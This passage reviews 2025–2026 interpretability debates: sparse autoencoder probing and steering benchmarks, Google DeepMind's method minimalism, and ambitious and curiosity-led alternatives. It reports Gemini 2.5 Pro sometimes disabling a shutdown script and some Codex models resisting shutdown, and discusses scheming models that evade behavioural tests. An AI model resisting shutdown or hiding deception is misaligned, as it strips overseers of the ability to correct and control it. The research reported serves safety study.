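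SAEs did keep one advantage, seen in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A quarter of the dataset's labels appeared to be wrong, judging by the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels.

### Steering with SAEs

Researchers also hoped that SAEs would provide better steering vectors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of SAE latents. Each method had to make a Gemma 2 model include a given concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any of them is low.

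Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.89 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, scored 0.62, and a steering vector made by subtracting average activations scored 0.24. SAEs scored 0.17. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatically written descriptions, which often named particular words instead of broader ideas.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) followed up on this suspicion. They matched latents to the tags that users gave posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches, and adjusted the steering strength for each latent. With tags from several of the forums, SAEs came close to the LoRA score but still trailed prompting.

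This shows that the original test underrated SAEs, but it is less clear by how much. Jørgensen and Hansen reused the LoRA score from the original benchmark instead of measuring it on their new concepts. Prompting did better on these concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. Their procedure also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research.

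Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs that are easier to interpret are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured interpretability by asking a language model to describe each latent and then predict which texts would activate it. When they compared every pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better in roughly 65% of pairs and worse in 35%, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.30.

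Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering with these worked 53% better on average than steering with latents chosen by the best earlier method, so some of the poor results for SAEs probably came from choosing the wrong latents. But among the newly selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. So interpretability, at least as this automatic score measures it, is a weak substitute for testing a method on the task itself.

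### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

Smith and colleagues did not think their own test was enough to justify a change of direction, so they also considered the results of Kantamneni's and Wu's groups and a failed attempt to use SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Any one of these tasks might have suited SAEs badly, but the team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. The team made research on SAEs a lower priority and turned to comparing related models, studying deceptive model organisms and interpreting reasoning models. Google DeepMind later said that without tasks it would have struggled to reach this conclusion with any confidence.

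In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, SAE latents also did no better than vectors from contrasting prompts. A partial exception is a study Google DeepMind mentions, in which SAEs did better at classifying personal data, although they did worse when all the data were in English.

One critic of drawing conclusions about SAEs from such tests, commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, argued that even an ideal SAE, with no error and a clear meaning for every latent, might lose to a dense probe. The task might require more concepts than a sparse probe is allowed to use, or the model might not represent the relevant concept at the layer under test, while a dense probe can still combine many weak clues. An ideal SAE would still be extremely valuable for working out how a model functions.

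A reader of the harmful-intent study added that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A linear probe learns the labellers' concept, while a good SAE would find the model's, which may better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested that predicting whether the model will refuse would be a fairer task.

One reply to the first commenter accepted that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover a model's concepts. But an SAE that captures those concepts and misses the ones people need to detect is much less useful in practice. The reply also asked for tasks that would show the value of understanding how a model works. That request is reasonable whether or not an ideal SAE would win at probing.

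Marks thought the team had chosen tasks on which interpretability had little chance of beating other methods. Harmful prompts are easy to collect and label, so, by his rule for choosing problems, an ordinary classifier should do well. Nanda answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that it counts against SAEs if they fail where a simple probe succeeds. He agreed that the tasks could have been substantially better and asked for suggestions. The tests are therefore good evidence about a use of SAEs many people had hoped for, but weaker evidence about the problems Marks considers most promising.

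SAEs have a better record at discovering things that nobody was looking for. The question marks in the team's own data are a small example, and the latents for familiar names and the solutions to the auditing game are more important ones. A comment on the study by Smith and colleagues compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which give a rough first picture of data but divide it in odd places. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they usually do better with labelled examples. The commenter was unsure whether SAEs are the best way to find hypotheses, since methods that use fewer resources and don't need access to a model's internals can also suggest them.

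The team thinks SAEs belong in a researcher's toolkit. Consistent with that view, it released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its open collection of SAEs, in December 2025, three weeks after announcing its pivot. The release is not evidence that SAEs beat simpler methods.

The Stanford commentary *Methodological disaster zone* argues that the field overreacted in both directions. It says researchers rushed to SAEs in 2024, before the method had a record of success, and mostly ignored negative results until influential insiders voiced doubts. By its account, they then abandoned SAEs abruptly, as if learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves had shown that carpentry is useless. If this is right, researchers changed their minds partly because of who reported the task results.

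### Marks's fair fight

Marks asks for a "fair fight" between elaborate methods and simpler ones. All the methods should have the same data and the same access to the model, and they should include the best simple method that exists, even if the researcher has not thought of it. His own work shows how hard it is to meet this standard.

In the experiment with biographies of nurses and professors, Marks's group removed the concept of gender by switching off the SAE latents related to it. This method, called SHIFT, can include a little more training afterwards. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) reports a much simpler method, which is to delete words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the biographies and train an ordinary probe. The table shows accuracy on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

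| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on the biased biographies | 63% |
| SHIFT, 55 latents switched off | 88.5% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 latents at the word-input stage switched off | 85.6% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% |
| Training on unbiased biographies | 93% |

The word-deletion result came from a probe on an earlier layer than the one SHIFT used. At SHIFT's layer, deleting words gave 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT without further training. The simple method therefore did not clearly beat SHIFT, but it came close enough that the experiment no longer showed a need for SAEs.

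Marks agreed. He replied that the experiment still showed that SHIFT worked as intended, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He was not convinced that SHIFT would succeed on tasks where deleting words fails. Most of its effect came from ten latents that respond to individual words, so it might be little more than an elaborate way of deleting words, and might fail in the same cases. He thought only tests on harder tasks could settle the matter. SHIFT can, however, reveal a misleading cue nobody had noticed, whereas people can delete gendered words only if they already suspect that gender is the problem.

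### Trying simple methods first

Google DeepMind draws a general rule from such cases and calls it method minimalism. Researchers should choose a problem where they expect an understanding of the model to help, and then try the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, training a linear probe and adding a steering vector. Researchers should develop a new method only when the standard ones have failed on a task that matters, and then compare it with those methods. The team would welcome a very complex method that demonstrably worked, but each added part means more settings to adjust, more room for bugs and slower work on large models.

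The team followed this rule when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a set of maths problems on a computer. Its instructions included a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished the set. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, and the team wanted to know whether there was a harmless explanation.

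Methods that use a model's internals took substantial resources to apply to Gemini, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it sometimes gave priority to the problems. If that explanation was right, a clearer instruction should make it comply. The researchers told Gemini that shutdown took absolute priority, after which it always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

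The explanation does not cover every model. Palisade, a group that studies shutdown resistance, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which are built for programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team speculates that such models may treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle. The team could not investigate further because outsiders have no access to the models' internals.

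## What do defenders of full understanding and of curiosity-led science object?

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind bases its advice on two premises. The first is that the main goal of the research should be to help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well, where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The second is that the research should produce benefits within about ten years. The team thinks either premise alone is enough to support part of the approach.

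A researcher who rejects the first premise and simply wants to know how neural networks work has little need for a North Star or a theory of change, but the team would still want this researcher to check findings on objective tasks. Someone who rejects the second premise can ignore some of the urgency. The team thinks AGI could well arrive within two to five years and especially values work that would be ready by then. But even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want regular feedback, because it believes long-term progress mostly comes in shorter steps and that researchers complete those steps faster with feedback.

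Most of the best-known critics also want AGI to go well, and some of them want feedback too. They disagree with the team about what should count as feedback and how early a project needs it.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) four days after the team announced its pivot, defending the programme the team had left. He gives two reasons for wanting to understand models even though less ambitious work has more immediate value.

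First, behaviour often can't settle which explanation is right. A scheming model and a well-behaved one may act identically in every test. Gao compares relying on behaviour to fixing a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, but the overall picture can mislead. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, notices many wrong assumptions at once. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment raises the same problem, because behaviour alone may not show whether steering created the misbehaviour.

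Second, AGI will probably look very different from current models, and Gao expects understanding to carry over better than tricks. People who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

In reply to the second argument, the Google DeepMind team says it expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models if AGI comes soon. If AGI comes later and looks different, the team argues, nobody knows which basic science will transfer, and much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well either. For people who worry about this, the team suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years and across model designs, such as superposition.

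### Two measures of understanding

Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, but denies that ambitious work lacks it. He proposes two kinds of measure.

Feature quality concerns explanations of single features inside a model. A researcher writes down when a feature should activate. A person or another model then predicts the feature's activations from this explanation alone, and the researcher replaces the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

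Circuit faithfulness concerns explanations of how several components produce a behaviour together. Gao mentions causal scrubbing, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation with one from a different input wherever the explanation implies that this won't change the result. If performance drops, the explanation has missed something.

Both measures are more demanding than the approximation error that Nanda's team spent 2024 reducing. An SAE can rebuild activations accurately and still fail the test of feature quality if nobody can explain its latents. So some of the team's complaints about approximation error do not apply to Gao's measures.

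Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker versions, and he defines progress as moving to stricter ones. But researchers have little incentive to adopt a harder test, because they may do better work than their predecessors and still report a result that looks no more impressive. Gao's remedy is for the field to value rigour more.

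As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. In 2022, researchers looked for the components that let a small language model choose the right name to finish a sentence. They found more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the researchers did not try to explain the model's other main type of layer. Gao and his colleagues trained new models in which few of the internal connections are active. They can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in these models with about half a dozen channels and neurons (a network's basic units), and one person can often fully understand the circuit in a day.

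The newer circuits also passed a slightly harder test. To check that nothing outside a circuit matters, researchers replace each activation outside it with that activation's average. If they average only over examples of the task, the average may still carry information that the examples share. Gao's group averaged over all of the model's training text, which removes more of that information.

Gao concedes that the two results are hard to compare, because his group built models to be readable while the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He does not expect the method to scale to the most capable models, but he hopes it could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, from which researchers would learn how to attempt GPT-2.

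### What counts as progress?

Gao and Nanda's team disagree mainly about what counts as progress. If Gao's group doubled its score on circuit faithfulness, he would call that progress, while Nanda's team would want to know what anyone can now do that they couldn't do before.

Gao points out that researchers who build more capable AI have advanced very quickly with imperfect measures, although AGI is hard to define. The comparison only partly supports him, because many measures of capability are tasks, such as writing working programs, where improvement has some value of its own. A higher faithfulness score is valuable only if it eventually leads to something else. Nobody knows what score would be enough to tell a scheming model from an honest one, and the team asked the same question about approximation error. But a researcher who can use only today's tasks may never build the tool needed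 for a problem nobody can yet test.

A commenter under Gao's post doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, the commenter argued, it is unattainable, because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't help, since a reliable answer must still rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would invalidate it. A more modest aim is an explanation that falls short of proof but is much more robust than what pragmatic methods offer. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this aim, but has found it hard in practice because components compensate for one another or work against one another. The commenter added that anyone who settles for this aim might as well call the work pragmatic.

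The same commenter likes most of the ambitious research programmes, thinks many of them are more likely to apply to future systems, and wants them to continue. The commenter mainly objects to arguments based on how good it would be to have something that is probably impossible.

Another commenter argued that ambitious work could be worthwhile even without reaching complete understanding. If developers find an internal sign of deception and train or select models to avoid it, they also reward models that hide the sign. Pragmatic methods may therefore stop helping beyond some point. With a deeper understanding, developers could correct the cause of the deception, and models might have more trouble hiding it. This commenter considers a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team sets a much higher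 bar, so the two sides could agree about the current state of ambitious research and still disagree about whether to fund it.

### New results on tiny models and on neurons

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, offered *AlgZoo* as a hard test. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with billions in language models. The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

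ARC counts a network as explained when someone can work out its accuracy by reasoning from its parameters instead of trying it on examples. In practice, this estimate should be as accurate as one from random examples that uses the same amount of computing. ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding, which adds up, in bits, every surprising fact the explanation relies on and any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

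The smallest case has 10 parameters and a list of two numbers. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of six regions, depending on the two inputs. In four regions the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, the answer depends on two coefficients that should be equal and nearly are, to within one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This mismatch implies an error rate of about

1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000,

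very close to the rate ARC measured. The explanation needed 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation involved, and so regards the network as fully understood.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes hopeless because their number grows exponentially with the network's depth. ARC more or less explained a network with 32 parameters by exploiting approximate symmetries, but failed on the next one it tried seriously, which has 432. It worked out five of that network's 16 hidden units, which keep track of the largest number seen so far with certain positions left out. Researchers used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one, but this didn't show how the trained network does the task.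 They couldn't explain most of its other units or turn what they knew into a good estimate of accuracy.

ARC's standard is much stricter than the one Gao's circuits have met, so this failure does not contradict his results, but it shows how far even ambitious researchers were from full understanding at the start of 2026. ARC wants an automatic procedure to produce such estimates, and says its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

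Results on larger models later in the year were more encouraging. Researchers had turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, which they explained by superposition. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped find the early evidence for this view. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence.

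In one important case, an image model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures were concepts that had broadened. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

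Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. If the hypothesis is right, superposition is a less durable topic than Nanda's team supposed, and there is one less reason to think that ambitious work must begin by untangling the network.

A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, includes something close to Gao's test of feature quality. The researchers had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model, then used the descriptions to simulate how strongly each neuron would activate. Substituting the simulated activations for a switched-off neuron undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This result covers only strong activations, but those seem to matter most, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers studied raised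 the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

Many neurons still remain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted the neurons that 23 open models needed for each token. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The group also noted that Tigges and colleagues, who reported keeping 7.8% of the active neurons, had left one always-active part of their model untouched. Including that part raises the share to about 18%. Even if every neuron has a clear description, someone still has to work out what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

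In related work that Anthropic published on 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responded to seemingly unrelated inputs, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but added the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

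The researchers also tested neurons on outside tasks, as Nanda's team asks of ambitious work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and helped show that most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it. The results resemble those for SAEs, which also did worse than trained classifiers but did better at discovery. Unlike SAEs, neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training.

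Researchers seeking full understanding made progress during 2026, mostly in describing the parts of large models. Their first practical results are useful but not a breakthrough, and they do not yet show that anyone can explain a whole model.

### The case for curiosity

David Bau, whose group made the Eiffel Tower edit, objects more to the demand for usefulness than to the team's choice of measure. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells how Venetian glassmakers turned from art to spectacles, a very practical product, and how a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo improved the instrument and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still hours away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no military purpose, and found the moons of Jupiter.

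Bau first presented this as an act of pure curiosity. A reader named Davi objected that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, added the background about Copernicus, and wrote that he did not mean to recommend "idle random musings". The corrected story is closer to Nanda's view, because Galileo knew which question his observations might answer. It still supports Bau's main point, since the answer had no practical use that anyone could have named as a goal.

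Bau also rejects part of the first premise. He considers detecting deception less important than helping people keep understanding a world full of intelligent machines, for instance by teaching them what only AI systems have learned. He also thinks researchers should ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no practical value. A North Star tied to the safety of AGI is the wrong one for someone with these aims.

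Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, shares the team's concern with safety. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, he argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He feared that this way of thinking leads people away from important discoveries.

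Rohin Shah, whom the team thanks for being right about many of its points before it was, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements. He thought several such lines of work, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know beforehand that they had succeeded.

Ngo then distinguished engineering, which tries to make models safer by whatever works, from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution will hold. He thinks engineering reduces risk only if we get lucky, and that it can also do harm. He also worried that pragmatic projects would drift from their original aims. For example, work to stop models from acting differently in tests might begin as an attempt to fix them and end as a way of producing evidence for politicians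 and company leaders. Shah agreed that any single project might backfire but expected the whole body of such work to reduce risk substantially. He argued that many ordinary improvements should change the odds of disaster unless it is almost certain or almost impossible.

A proxy task cannot settle this dispute for either side. Ngo could not learn from a good result on a current model whether the method will hold when it matters most. Famous breakthroughs are a poor guide to how often curiosity-led research succeeds, because people rarely remember the projects that failed. Another commenter added that curiosity had driven the AI progress that everyone was now worried about. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field set this aside to improve on more visible metrics. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

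The Google DeepMind team agrees with much of this. It thinks the most important discoveries may come from undirected exploration, and wants some of the field to pursue it. But its argument is about what an additional researcher should work on, and it expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven work already because many researchers enjoy that work most. The team has no count to support this, and says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. The argument also weakens as more people take the advice.

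The team also describes the choice as between exploring and exploiting. Months of persistence may lead to a discovery or to nothing, and the team says the hard part is working out which ideas are great. Its two-week limit is meant as a time to decide whether to continue, and researchers who see signs of progress can do so. Those whose approach has failed can try another on the same difficult problem. This is less hostile to long-term research than critics suggest, although some valuable long-term work might not show signs of progress every two weeks.

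### Positions in between

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which the team admires, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Lindsey starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries things until he understands what is going on. He finds tasks less helpful along the way and is wary of focusing on them too much. Christina Lu led one project under his supervision that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent this character. This gave them a task, which was to test whether holding the model to a high value on that direction made it harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities.

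Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have produced nothing if its members had looked for a task first. It attributes the group's success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, in which there is nearly always something to find. It doubts that many readers have these advantages. Lindsey's group has continued to work without looking for a task first. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) took a question from the study of consciousness and asked whether only a small part of what a model processes is available for it to report and reason with. They found evidence that this is so, and also used their method to audit models for misalignment.

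In December 2025, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposed a more technical compromise. It faults pragmatic researchers for paying too little attention to how models build complex computations out of simpler ones, and calls the ambitious programme indirect and possibly impossible. It recommends training AI assistants to do the interpreting. Researchers choose a task, such as predicting the effect of changing a model's internals, that an assistant can do well only by learning something important about those internals. They train the assistant on a very large number of examples and design it so that people can extract what it has learned.

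In the system that accompanied the proposal, one part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second part receives only this list and must use it to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's questions. Anyone can check the predictions, so they provide the kind of feedback Nanda wants. The task also rewards learning the model as completely as possible, which is what Gao wants, without requiring any person to keep all the detail in mind.

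People would then depend on the assistant's account, which may be partly invented. The short list of concepts is meant to limit this by tying each answer to something a person can inspect. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also suggests rewarding assistants for how well people perform with their help, possibly using another language model in place of the people.
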